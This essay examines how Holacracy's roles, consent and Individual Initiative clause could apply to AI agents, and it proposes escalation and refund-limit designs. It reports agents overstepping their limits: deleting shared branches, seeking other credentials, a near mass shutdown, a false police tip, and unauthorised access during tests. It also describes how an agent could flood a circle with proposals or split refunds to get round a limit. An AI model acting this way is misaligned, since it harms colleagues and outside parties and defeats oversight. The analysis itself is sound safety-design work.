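| Claude fills the role alone, as a non-Partner | Claude, and the Circle Lead for any of a Partner's duties that Claude leaves undone | The Circle Lead |
| Software can't fill a role, so the role is unfilled | The Circle Lead | The Circle Lead |
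| Claude and a Partner fill the role together | Both | The Partner |

If Claude filled the role alone, the Circle Lead would also become a Role Lead, but only to the extent that Claude neglected a Partner's duties. Those duties include answering colleagues' requests, sharing progress and estimating when work will be finished, all of which Claude could probably do. A Role Lead must also look for tensions, and Claude might miss some. For example, it might produce a finance report on time for years without noticing that nobody read it because it left out a cash forecast.

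The duty to notice would then fall to the Circle Lead. This happens automatically, so the lead could be responsible for a neglected duty without knowing it. A lead with ten agents would have ten roles to watch. Naming a Partner to share the role would be safer. The non-Partner clause wouldn't apply, because a Partner would already be leading the role. Everyone would also know whom to ask about the role.

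The Holacracy constitution's rules on joining and leaving fit an agent even less well. Roles go to people who are willing to fill them, and those people may resign unless they have agreed otherwise. Claude can refuse a request, and Anthropic lets some models end conversations with abusive users. But if Claude refused to write a company's finance report, the company could connect another model to write it.

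Anthropic is unsure what an agreement from Claude would mean. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, asks what sort of consent Claude can give to research on it, and says similar questions apply to earning money from Claude and restricting its options. It also acknowledges an imbalance of information and power between Anthropic and Claude. If a company showed Claude the Holacracy constitution, Claude might well say it agreed to be bound. But Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, and the company chose what to show it, so the answer would be poor evidence of an independent choice.

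### What consent does, and what can replace it

Whether this matters depends on why an organisation needs consent. In Holacracy, consent binds members to the rules, reveals the harm a change might cause, and makes someone answerable for the outcome.

Software can largely replace consent as a way of making rules binding. An organisation asks for a Partner's agreement partly because it can't directly control what a person does, but a harness can block an agent's tool call whether or not the agent accepts the rule. In the forum post *Sociocracy for Governing AI Agents*, a doctoral student describes arranging coding agents into "circles", one for overall direction and others for implementation. Each circle is a single agent, so there is no group to ask for consent. The student's impression was that the division of labour was still useful.

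A harness can't enforce every rule. A program can check whether an agent is about to write to a certain folder, but somebody has to judge whether an impact on a colleague's work is "material". For rules that require judgment, the company depends on the agent's training and on whoever reviews its actions. Enforcing the rules also doesn't settle whether they are fair to the agent, if it has interests of its own. Askell and Carlsmith treat that as an open question.

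Software can find some of the harms that people now raise as Objections. An Objection concerns harm to a role's work, so an agent doesn't need feelings to find one. If a circle proposed new expense categories, Claude might be the first to see that the finance report could no longer compare this year with last year. It could also check the proposal against every other role's records. But it might miss harm that nobody had written down, such as a customer's annoyance or a colleague's exhaustion, so people affected by a change would still need a chance to object.

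The software can't replace a person who answers for the result. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents can't. The law may not automatically hold a person responsible instead. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers a founder who staffs a company with AI agents, and notes that the agents are not legal persons and that it could be difficult to hold the founder liable for what they do.

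The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's comparison of Claude to an experienced professional whom others trust to use judgment. Professionals earn that trust partly because they can lose their licence or face a lawsuit, but Claude has "no license to revoke, no liability to attach". The point about licences is too strong for an agent inside a company, because the company can withdraw the agent's permissions in seconds, although that doesn't compensate anyone for the harm. Anthropic takes "full responsibility for our actions", but that statement is about its own conduct and wouldn't make it answerable for a wrong figure in de Morree's report.

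Naming a responsible person helps only if that person checks the work. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports research in which managers scrutinised AI "employees" less than AI tools. Heil's *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026) says that managers who review an "AI employee's" work also pass more of it on to others. If this holds for small companies, de Morree might check a draft less carefully when he thinks of Claude as the finance reporter rather than as a program he uses. Heil adds that checking an answer against its source does not show that anyone keeps the source accurate. For example, de Morree could confirm that every number in the report matched a spreadsheet that was out of date.

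Someone also has to answer for the permissions an agent gives. Suppose the finance reporter controlled a spreadsheet as its domain, and Claude agreed to let a colleague delete a column. De Morree might later insist that he had never agreed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which a customer's agent gives a company consent that the customer then disowns. Checking the customer's identity doesn't resolve the dispute, because it establishes nothing about the agent. The paper proposes that organisations refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Inside a company, it would be simpler to record which permissions each agent may grant alone.

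### Agents as members of a circle

An organisation may decide how it grants Partner status, as long as new Partners agree to the constitution. A company could accept an AI agent's typed agreement and let the agent take part in governance like anyone else. The governance process would then have to work even when one member can argue without getting tired.

Suppose a circle proposed to stop the finance agent from reading the payroll file. The agent could object that its report would no longer include wages, the company's largest cost. The Objection would meet all four criteria because the omission would harm the circle's reporting, limit the agent's role, be a new problem and be certain to happen. An agent could make a similar case against almost any limit on its access, since a limit usually makes some task harder. The Facilitator could then normally mark the Objection as resolved only when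 the agent confirmed that it was.

The agent's argument in that example is true, but the Facilitator, who may not judge accuracy, would have to accept a false one too. Among people, the rule against judging accuracy works partly because inventing objections takes effort and loses them goodwill. A language model can produce a plausible argument for each criterion in seconds and has no goodwill to lose. The good-faith rule might not help, because an agent could suggest amendments as easily as it raised objections and so appear cooperative.

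An agent's arguments might also serve someone outside the company. Riedl and Desai warn of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller. An agent with a similar bias could object to a proposal to change software suppliers, and the Facilitator could not reject the Objection because of its motive.

An AI agent could make more proposals than a circle has time to consider. Requiring a real example for each wouldn't limit them much, because an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a day would meet plenty of real obstacles. Suppose it sent 40 written proposals to a circle of eight people in one morning. At six minutes per proposal, each member would need four hours to consider them all, for a total of 32 hours. If the circle had set a two-day deadline for objections, any proposal that nobody answered in time would pass,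 and members would be approving changes to their own authority the way tired reviewers approve prompts.

Any member can have a written proposal moved to a meeting, which would slow the agent down. But participants in a meeting may also add as many agenda items as they like. The Facilitator can usually put other people's items first, but must put a call for an election before everything else if a participant asks, so an agent could fill a meeting with elections.

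In those elections, the Facilitator proposes the candidate with the most nominations. If a company gave ten roles to ten copies of one model, their ten nominations might all follow the same reasoning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes experiments in which a small group of language-model agents kept pushing an alternative convention and changed the whole population's consensus once the group reached a critical size. Those agents were choosing conventions among themselves, so people might be harder to sway.

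Researchers have mostly tested agents in governance under cooperative conditions. *AgentCity* (2026) reviews one experiment in which agents proposed policies, deliberated and voted, but nobody tried to abuse the process. Another experiment compared voting methods using only agents that voted sincerely. These experiments suggest that agents can follow the steps of a meeting, but they didn't test whether a meeting could withstand an agent that exploited its rules.

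A company could let agents contribute without making them members. For governance and other organisational standards, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) suggests the rule "The system proposes; humans approve." Nestr's connector comes close to this, with tools that let an assistant draft a governance proposal, submit it for voting and list the proposals awaiting its user's vote. The documentation lists no tool for casting a vote.

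Approval alone wouldn't prevent a flood of proposals, since people would still have to read everything the agent submitted. The circle could instead require a Partner to present each of the agent's proposals in a meeting as their own and justify it under the usual tests. Most people could do that for only a few proposals at a time, which would limit how fast the agent could change the rules.

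## Acting outside one's authority: Holacracy's exception and AI agents that overstepped

Holacracy's "Individual Initiative" clause lets people break its rules in some situations. The clause suits someone who sees a problem, means well and can't wait for permission. AI agents have already acted in ways that partly fit that description. In several cases Anthropic has published, Claude went further than anyone had asked while trying to finish a task.

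### The Individual Initiative clause

Under Holacracy's constitution, a Partner may exceed a role's authority or break a rule only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The Partner is acting in good faith for the purpose or accountabilities of some role in the organisation.
2. The Partner believes the action would resolve or prevent more tension for the organisation than it would create.
3. The action doesn't commit the organisation to spending that the Partner isn't already authorised to make.
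4. If the action would violate a policy or a domain, the Partner believes that much value would be lost by waiting for permission or for a rule change.

The role in the first condition doesn't have to be one the Partner fills. Suppose a salesperson notices that a page of the company's website is showing customers' home addresses. The website is the Webmaster's domain, and the Webmaster is on a long flight. The salesperson may take the page down, because every hour of delay exposes more people. If the page only looked bad, the fourth condition would fail and the salesperson would have to ask first.

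Afterwards, the salesperson must explain the action to every Role Lead they believe it may have significantly affected. If one of those Role Leads asks, the salesperson must help resolve any tension the action caused, perhaps by restoring the rest of the page. The salesperson must also not do anything similar again if a Role Lead asks them not to. Explaining and repairing come before regular work, unless the Circle Lead of a circle that contains all the affected roles decides otherwise.

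Only a Partner may use the clause, so an AI agent that isn't a Partner can't rely on it. The person it works for may not be able to either. If a programmer keeps the role and uses the agent as a tool, presumably the programmer's beliefs are what count, and a programmer who is asleep when the agent acts has no belief about whether a particular deletion can wait. A company that wanted its agents to have an exception would need to write one for them.

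### How agents have overstepped

In March 2026, Anthropic published several examples adapted from its internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. The forty branches come from one of these, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began looking for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In a third, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

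Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents from honestly mistaken ones. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but takes steps the user wouldn't approve, such as using a credential it happened to find. A mistaken agent misjudges what its action will affect, perhaps because it thinks a shared branch is its own.

In August, Anthropic described a much larger case. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, which are small units of software running on a shared group of computers. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. Claude Code's classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

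Claude got further in the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

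One of the sites belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page collected tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, suggesting that it might have information about a listed case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

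Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the October report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR.

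According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks that tasks stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access might have prevented some of the failures. This fits what Yang and colleagues found when they added a written scope to requests. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so they are evidence of how agents overstep, not how often.

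### A guessed job and a false tip

The table applies the four conditions to two of these cases. Where an entry contains "if", it supposes something about what the agent believed.

| Condition | Cancelling the job with the most similar name | Sending the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith on behalf of some role | Met. The agent was trying to do what the user had asked. | Probably met. The agent was carrying out the task it had been given. |
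| Belief that the action prevents more tension than it creates | Met if the agent thought the job was the user's. | Met if the agent thought the form was a harmless place to practise. |
| No unauthorised spending | Unclear. Disposing of significant property counts as spending, and the job might contain days of a colleague's work. | Met. Sending the form cost the company nothing. |
| Belief that waiting would lose much value | Met if the agent thought an unwanted job was tying up expensive machines. | Not met. A made-up example could wait indefinitely. |

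Suppose the job belonged to a colleague and had an hour left to run. An agent that mistook it for the user's could sincerely meet both conditions about belief, because cancelling the user's own job would have been useful and leaving it running would have wasted money. Only the spending condition depends on the facts alone, and it wouldn't have helped in time, since the agent had no reason to think a colleague's property was involved.

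An agent that mistakenly believed the job was the user's own probably wouldn't consult the clause, because cancelling the user's own job breaks no rule. Stricter conditions wouldn't have protected the colleague, but checking who owned the job might have.

An overeager agent is more likely to know that it has reached a limit, but it can meet the fourth condition too easily. An agent that hits a login error at two in the morning may believe that waiting for its user would waste the night, and it may be right. Almost any restriction on an unfinished task gives it the same reason not to wait, so an agent with the habit Anthropic calls persistence could invoke the exception nearly every time something blocked it.

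The exception also doesn't cover the false tip because the people who adopt Holacracy's constitution can hand over only the powers they hold, and no company has the power to authorise false tips on a police website. Under the clause, only tension "for the Organization" counts, so a detective's wasted afternoon or a family's false hope would matter only if it caused trouble for the company.

An agent can have good grounds for a belief about harm and still be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The test environment was actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised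 real-world systems during testing* (2026). A model that believed its instructions would not have expected to harm anyone.

Correcting the belief may not be enough. Anthropic reports that when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The tested models were also running without their usual safeguards. Still, the result is a reason not to let an exception depend on the agent's own assessment of harm, since an agent can recognise the danger and go ahead anyway.

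### Why repair needs detection and memory

Unlike the salesperson who takes down a webpage, an agent that cancels the wrong job doesn't know that it owes someone an explanation. The clause requires it to explain itself only to Role Leads it believes it has affected, so the same mistake that caused the harm also keeps it from knowing that it should report it.

Somebody else then has to notice. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's message to the police to 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police hadn't known about the tip until then. If it had reached a detective in July, they could have spent more than eleven weeks on it before anyone explained. Holacracy's clause wouldn't have entitled the police to an explanation, because the actor has to give one only to Role Leads.

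Finding such cases afterwards can require a very large search. Anthropic first looked through roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts it had missed. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. That is fairly reassuring about the rest of those records, but the January incident went undetected for about seven months. A small company that gave roles to agents would struggle to run a search on that scale.

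Agents have an advantage here because a harness can log every tool call, so an investigator needn't rely on anyone's memory. Claude also never tried to conceal evidence in the four security incidents. If the company's records showed who held each domain, the harness could notify the owner whenever an agent affected something outside its role, without waiting for the agent to notice.

The duty to refrain depends on remembering the request. If the Webmaster asks the salesperson not to take pages down again, the salesperson will probably remember next month. An agent may start its next session without any record of the request unless somebody has stored it. Even within a session, Claude Code can lose a limit that the user stated only in conversation. If a company runs ten copies of the agent, the request has to reach all ten.

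The company could turn the request into a deny rule, which every copy would have to obey. But the clause forbids "similar" initiatives, and a deny rule has to be more exact. Suppose an agent had published an internal report on a public code-sharing site. A rule against that site wouldn't stop the agent from using another, and a rule against all outside websites might stop it from doing its job.

Anthropic's two responses to the October cases both avoid the problem of memory. Retraining can affect every copy of a future model, but it is slow and can't deal with one colleague's request. Cutting off live web access works immediately, whatever a model remembers, but it also rules out evaluations that need the live web.

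Neither detection nor memory helps when the damage is permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a colleague's branch.

### Stopping and preserving

An agent does not need Holacracy's exception to stop its own work. Forkast quotes Anthropic's account of the first three security incidents, in which one model concluded that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic called this "the behavior we most want to see". Only the most recent of the three models did this, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a trend.

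An exception matters when the damage comes from something the agent doesn't control. Suppose an agent is updating a product catalogue at three in the morning and notices that another team's script is replacing customers' addresses with blanks, 300 a minute. The script is another role's domain, and its owner will wake in five hours. By then, it will have erased 90,000 addresses. A person would probably stop the script, and the owner would be grateful. An agent's speed makes its mistakes more harmful, but here it would help the agent stop the script before many more addresses were lost. Without an exception, the agent could only send a message and wait.

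The mass shutdown in August is a strong argument against letting agents freely stop things but not start or change them. Claude was stopping things, and it would have destroyed other people's training jobs if the classifier hadn't intervened. An agent that believed two thousand processes were stuck could sincerely say that it was preventing waste.

A safer exception would let an agent pause a process or copy data that is at risk, but not shut anything down for good or delete it. It could have these limits:

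- A person must be able to resume the process without losing work.
- The agent must identify damage already under way, with evidence that a person can check.
- The agent may use only the access it already has, and may not affect another organisation's systems.
- The agent must alert the owner and whoever is on call at once, and leave the next decision to them.
- The agent may pause only one process before a person responds.

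The agent could pause the address script, copy the remaining addresses and wake somebody up. If the blanks turned out to be intentional, the owner could restart the script and would have lost some time. The harness could enforce much of this by giving the agent a tool that can only pause things and blocking a second use until a person replied. An agent with only that tool couldn't carry out a mass shutdown, whatever it believed.

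Even pausing a process can do harm. If an agent paused an online shop's payment system because of a few odd transactions, the shop would lose every order until somebody restarted it. Owners would therefore have to decide in advance which of their processes an agent may pause. The agent would then break no rule by pausing those processes, because a Holacracy policy can grant permission to affect a domain before anyone asks.

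That is probably the better way to write the exception, although, unlike Individual Initiative, it doesn't cover unforeseen emergencies. People can't list every emergency in advance, so an agent will sometimes have to wait for an answer while avoidable damage happens. But it can still raise the alarm, and an alarm at 3 a.m. is an improvement if nobody would otherwise have noticed the problem before morning. A general permission to break rules would avoid some of that waiting, but it would also cover every agent that sincerely overestimates the harm delay would cause.

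## Writing a role for an AI agent: experiments, designs and a worked example

An AI agent with a written role may do worse work than an agent without one. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Victoria Dochkina calls fixed roles for agents an "anti-pattern". A language model can switch from architect to analyst between two tasks without the retraining that people need when they change jobs. On this view, giving an agent one fixed job copies a limit that only people have.

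### An experiment against fixed roles

Dochkina ran about 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The easiest tasks needed knowledge of one field, such as reviewing the security of a software interface. The hardest involved conflicting interests, such as a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a finance chief and a legal team. The table compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Method | How agents got their roles | Pilot score | Later score |
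|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigned them | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent chose in turn, after seeing the finished work of those before it | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Agents announced their intentions, then chose | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | All agents chose at once, using a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini. The later test used 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks with several dependent phases. Another language model scored the solutions from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use.

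Agents that chose their roles one after another scored 14% higher than agents given roles by a coordinator, and the gain was about 12% with two other models. But the agents that chose their roles could also see what the others had finished, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel and couldn't. Dochkina attributes the gain mainly to this access to finished work, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a role.

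In a smaller comparison, using groups of eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their own roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5, a weaker model, scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Fixed roles thus lowered the stronger model's score by 0.020 and raised the weaker model's by 0.055.

A model acting as judge gave all of these scores, and it may prefer long answers. The tasks were also all synthetic. The scores measure quality, not harm, so an agent that wrote an excellent report after opening files it had no right to read could still score well. Dochkina did track risk, including compliance failures, but risk made up only 15% of a separate combined index.

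In this experiment, a role was a specialism, the part of the problem an agent took on. A Holacracy role also sets authority, and a company can fix an agent's authority while letting the agent choose its method. An agent that handles refunds could choose whether to check the customer's photo or the order record first, and still be unable to pay out $5,000. Dochkina proposes a similar division, in which people alone would set an organisation's mission and values, and agents would control coordination details such as batch size. The experiment is a good reason to keep an agent's accountabilities broad and avoid scripting its steps, but it gives no reason to remove the limits on its authority.

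### A simulated company with minimal roles

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested roles that specified almost nothing about method. It simulated an online shop staffed entirely by agents running GPT-5.6-Sol. Each role consisted of the business data it was responsible for and the types of decision it could propose, such as changing a price or ordering stock. It contained no procedure, deadline or rule on when to escalate. Every agent could read the same data, so the roles differed only in what the agents could do.

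Each proposal went to an agent acting as chief executive, and the approved ones took effect at the end of the simulated week. The roles didn't need an escalation rule because nothing happened without approval. A real shop that answers customers all day couldn't wait until the end of the week to act on every decision.

The chief executive rejected 29% of proposals on restocking and logistics, 25% on advertising and pricing, and 13% on quality problems. Its instructions didn't tell it to examine spending more closely, but it rejected proposals most often in the two categories that directly committed money. This is mildly encouraging, although a high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejected proposals were bad.

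Agents also made requests directly to one another, much as Role Leads do in Holacracy. The quality engineer could detect defective goods, but only the supply chain role could put them on hold. The two roles exchanged work 1,299 times without going through the chief executive.

Zeng and colleagues then gave the company ten problems and ran each one twice for eight simulated weeks. They counted a run as a success if the company proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it. The company succeeded in 11 of the 20 runs and did part of what was needed in four more. One problem was a backlog of 32 refund claims, half for damaged orders and half for orders that had arrived intact. In both runs, the company refunded the damaged orders and paid nothing on the others. Two runs are too few to establish an error rate, but agents with very little instruction could do this kind of work.

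The failures are more useful to someone writing a role. In one case, the supply lead found 19 products still on sale with no stock and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent detailed replies and marked the task complete without pausing any of the products. Holacracy's duty to answer requests wouldn't have caught this, because the demand lead did answer. A program could have caught it by keeping the request open while the products were still on sale.

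In another case, six products were off sale even though the company had them in stock. The demand lead had the data and the authority to put them back on sale, but it was working on something else and acted only after the supply lead wrote to it. So an agent may leave a problem unfixed even when its role lets it act. A company can reduce this risk by making regular checks for such problems one of the role's accountabilities.

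### Escalation as a software operation

An agent that works all day needs a way to hold one action while the rest of its work continues. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats escalation as an operation that the surrounding software carries out. One layer of the software, or "plane", decides whether the agent may act. The other four enforce that decision on the company's networks, identities, devices and data. An escalation has four steps:

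1. The software stops the agent before the action takes effect and saves its current state.
2. It sends the details to someone with more authority, who may be a person, another agent or a separate approval process.
3. It records the request as pending, and the agent stays suspended.
4. When the reply arrives, the software applies it and the agent continues from the saved state.

A reviewer can approve or reject the agent's request, change the action, or let the agent continue with fewer permissions. If an agent asked to refund $320, the reviewer could change the amount to $160 without making the agent start again.

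Tallam's escalation suspends the agent until someone replies. An instruction to "ask when unsure" is much weaker, because the agent can ask and then go ahead anyway. Holacracy's announcement rule allows silence to count as consent, but a suspended agent can't treat it that way. Tallam also describes an operation that pauses the agent and can let it resume when a time limit runs out, and another that makes the software reconsider at a deadline. Escalation has no time limit, so whoever writes the role must decide what happens when nobody answers.

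Tallam tested the core of the decision layer but has not tested the whole design with a working agent. The core took less than ten microseconds per decision, so the checking would add almost no delay, and nearly all of the waiting would be for the person who has to reply.

### When the written rules differ from practice

Before a company gives an agent its written rules, it should find out whether its staff follow them. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that a company's rules on who may decide exist in several versions that diverge over time. The handbook may give one limit and the software may enforce another, while staff follow a third that they learned from colleagues. Staff have quietly used their own judgment to handle these differences, and that judgment is lost when an agent decides instead.

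Shariff proposes recording each grant of authority as six items: who may act, what they may do, what they may do it to, in what context, on what justification, and how far the written authority differs from the authority used in practice. Shariff calls the last item the DNA-Coefficient. One proposed way to estimate it is to compare the written rules with a log of actual decisions. Shariff has not yet piloted the method.

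Comparing the written rules with what staff actually do is useful even without a formal score. Suppose a shop's handbook lets support staff refund up to $500, but everyone asks a senior colleague about anything over $200. A new employee would learn this within a week, whereas an agent with only the handbook would refund $450 without asking. The shop could examine its last 200 refunds and count those in which staff departed from the handbook. If there were 30, or 15%, someone would have to decide case by case whether staff had ignored a good rule or made up for a bad one.

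The shop should write the $200 limit into the role only if it still wants that limit, not just because it appears in the log. At CashCo, staff kept deferring to former managers, and a log would have recorded that deference as normal practice.

### A role for a refund agent

The following role is for an imaginary shop that normally pays about 30 refunds a day, averaging $40 each.

| Part of the role | What the shop writes | What puts it into effect |
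|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Return the money the shop owes its customers, and no more. | The agent's judgment |
| Accountabilities | Deciding refund claims. Explaining decisions to customers. Recording the evidence for each payment. Reporting claims that the rules don't fit. | The agent, with a weekly check by the owner |
| Domain | The queue of refund claims. | Other roles can read the queue but not change it. |
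| Policy on single orders | The agent may pay up to $100 if the order record supports the claim. It must ask before paying more. It may never pay more than $500. | The payment tool |
| Policy on totals | The agent may pay at most $2,000 a day and make at most ten payments an hour. | The payment tool |
| Human owner | Ines, a support manager, leads the role and answers for its results. | The shop's list of roles |
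| Escalation route | Ines first, then the duty manager after 15 minutes. | The payment tool holds the payment and sends the request. |
| If nobody answers | The payment stays on hold. The agent tells the customer when a person will reply and moves on to other claims. | The payment tool and the agent |

Ines is the Role Lead and the agent is a tool she uses. The role therefore has a Partner who can answer for it, and the arrangement doesn't require the agent's consent. The shop's payment account is outside the role's domain, and whoever controls the money would have to authorise the $2,000 a day in advance.

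Suppose a customer sends a photo of a broken $80 lamp, and the order record shows that the shop delivered it the day before. The agent pays at once. Another customer wants $320 back for a scratched chair. The payment tool holds the payment and sends Ines the photo, the order record and the agent's recommendation. She thinks the scratch is minor and reduces the amount to $160.

If the customer complains, the agent might try to make up the difference with two store credits of $80 each, both under the $100 limit. Tallam warns that support agents could avoid a limit on refunds this way, by issuing a series of small credits, and proposes attaching the approval to the power to give away value, whichever tool the agent uses. But if every use of that power needed approval, the agent would have to ask about the broken lamp too. If small payments were exempt, it could still split a large one. The payment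 tool therefore has to add up everything the agent has given on one order, including credits and free replacements, and compare the total with the limit. With $160 already paid on the chair, the first $80 credit would go to Ines for approval.

At night, Ines and the duty manager may both be asleep. Holding the payment is usually safer, since the shop can still pay later but would struggle to recover money from a customer. However, a customer with a genuine claim then has to wait, and some regulators are starting to limit such waits. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a rule for customers stuck with a chatbot. From 1 January 2027, a business must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back. A shop with nobody on duty at night would need the callback, which the agent could arrange without authority to settle the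 claim.

### When asking is worth the cost

The $100 limit comes from a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of asking.

If the agent pays without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer catches some of the errors and the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the shop also pays *c*. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

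*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, a wrong payment costs $500, and a review costs $2 (two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour).

| What the agent does | Expected loss from errors | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without asking | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Asks a reviewer who catches 90% of errors | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Asks a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors | $8.64 | $2.00 | $10.64 |

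The careful reviewer prevents $9 of expected loss for $2, while the careless one prevents only $1.36 for the same $2. With the careless reviewer, the shop would do slightly better if the agent never asked. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment on dangerous coding commands, and people who review refunds may do much better or worse. A shop can measure its own reviewers' rate by planting some false claims.

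Asking the careful reviewer saves money on refunds above about $111, which is why the role's limit is $100. Asking the careless one saves money only above about $735, more than the agent may ever spend on one order. Even so, the shop shouldn't let the agent pay $500 unchecked, since that still loses $10 on average. It could lower the maximum, or have a program compare each claim with the delivery record. A program that caught half the errors for five cents a claim would reduce the average cost to $5.05.

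The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing genuine claims. If Ines refused 1% of genuine claims, and each refusal cost the shop $100 in lost business, each review would cost about $1 more on average.

This way of deciding goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the lower threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and tried to fill in the appointment if it was above the higher one. A needless question annoys people less than a needless action, but it is a small nuisance when they do want the action.

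Horvitz derived the thresholds from the value of each possible outcome, such as LookOut acting when the user didn't want it to. Users could also set the thresholds directly, as the shop does with its $100 limit. If nobody answered a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Giving up was acceptable because the user could still open the calendar. LookOut asked people about their own wishes, which they presumably knew, whereas Ines has to work out whether a stranger's chair arrived scratched, so the formula for refunds needs *d*.

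*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar rule for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. At the last step before answering, the small model should hand over if the increase in the chance of a correct answer, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the handover. The two rules give the same result for the careful reviewer, who raises the chance of a correct decision from 98% to 99.8%, an improvement worth $9 when an error costs $500.

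Shaikh's main result is that the rule works only as well as the model's estimate of its own chance of being right. The most damaging case is a model that is confidently wrong. A refund agent that had misread a policy would estimate *p* as close to zero and would not ask. So the shop should take *p* from an audit of past refunds, not from the agent's own confidence.

A fixed confidence level also doesn't account for what is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of asking a question against the effort of answering it, on tasks including online shopping and flight booking. This method did as well as or better than the researchers' best hand-tuned rules.

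When an agent should ask a question also depends on who else is asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. It proves that no rule that treats each agent separately can always be best, because each question may delay another agent's. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, since it can keep working while it waits. The paper's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules.

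Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. But reviewers tire, as Anthropic's experiment suggested, so *d* probably falls with every question an agent asks. If Ines caught 90% of errors in the morning but less than 20% by late afternoon, asking her about a $500 refund would no longer be worth $2. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits this problem with an interruption budget, a cap on the number of questions an agent may ask. When the refund agent's questions run out, it should hold any remaining large claims for the next day, because otherwise asking more questions would give it more authority to decide alone.

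The formula can't give the agent authority it lacks, either. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to language models and adds that no benefit, however large, can outweigh a lack of authorisation. The agent might calculate that paying a $600 claim at once would keep a valuable customer and that asking Ines would waste time. It still isn't allowed to pay, because the $500 maximum is a limit on its authority, not an estimate of the risk.

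### Limits on totals and speed

An agent can obey the limit on every refund and still lose a lot of money. Suppose it wrongly treats "arrived late" as a kind of damage, and a customer posts this online. By morning, 3,000 people have claimed $40 each, which is below the $100 limit. Asking even a careful reviewer about one claim would prevent only 72 cents of expected loss, so an agent following the formula never asks, and it pays out $120,000. An employee who handled ten claims an hour would have paid $3,200 by the end of a shift, and would probably have become suspicious long before then.

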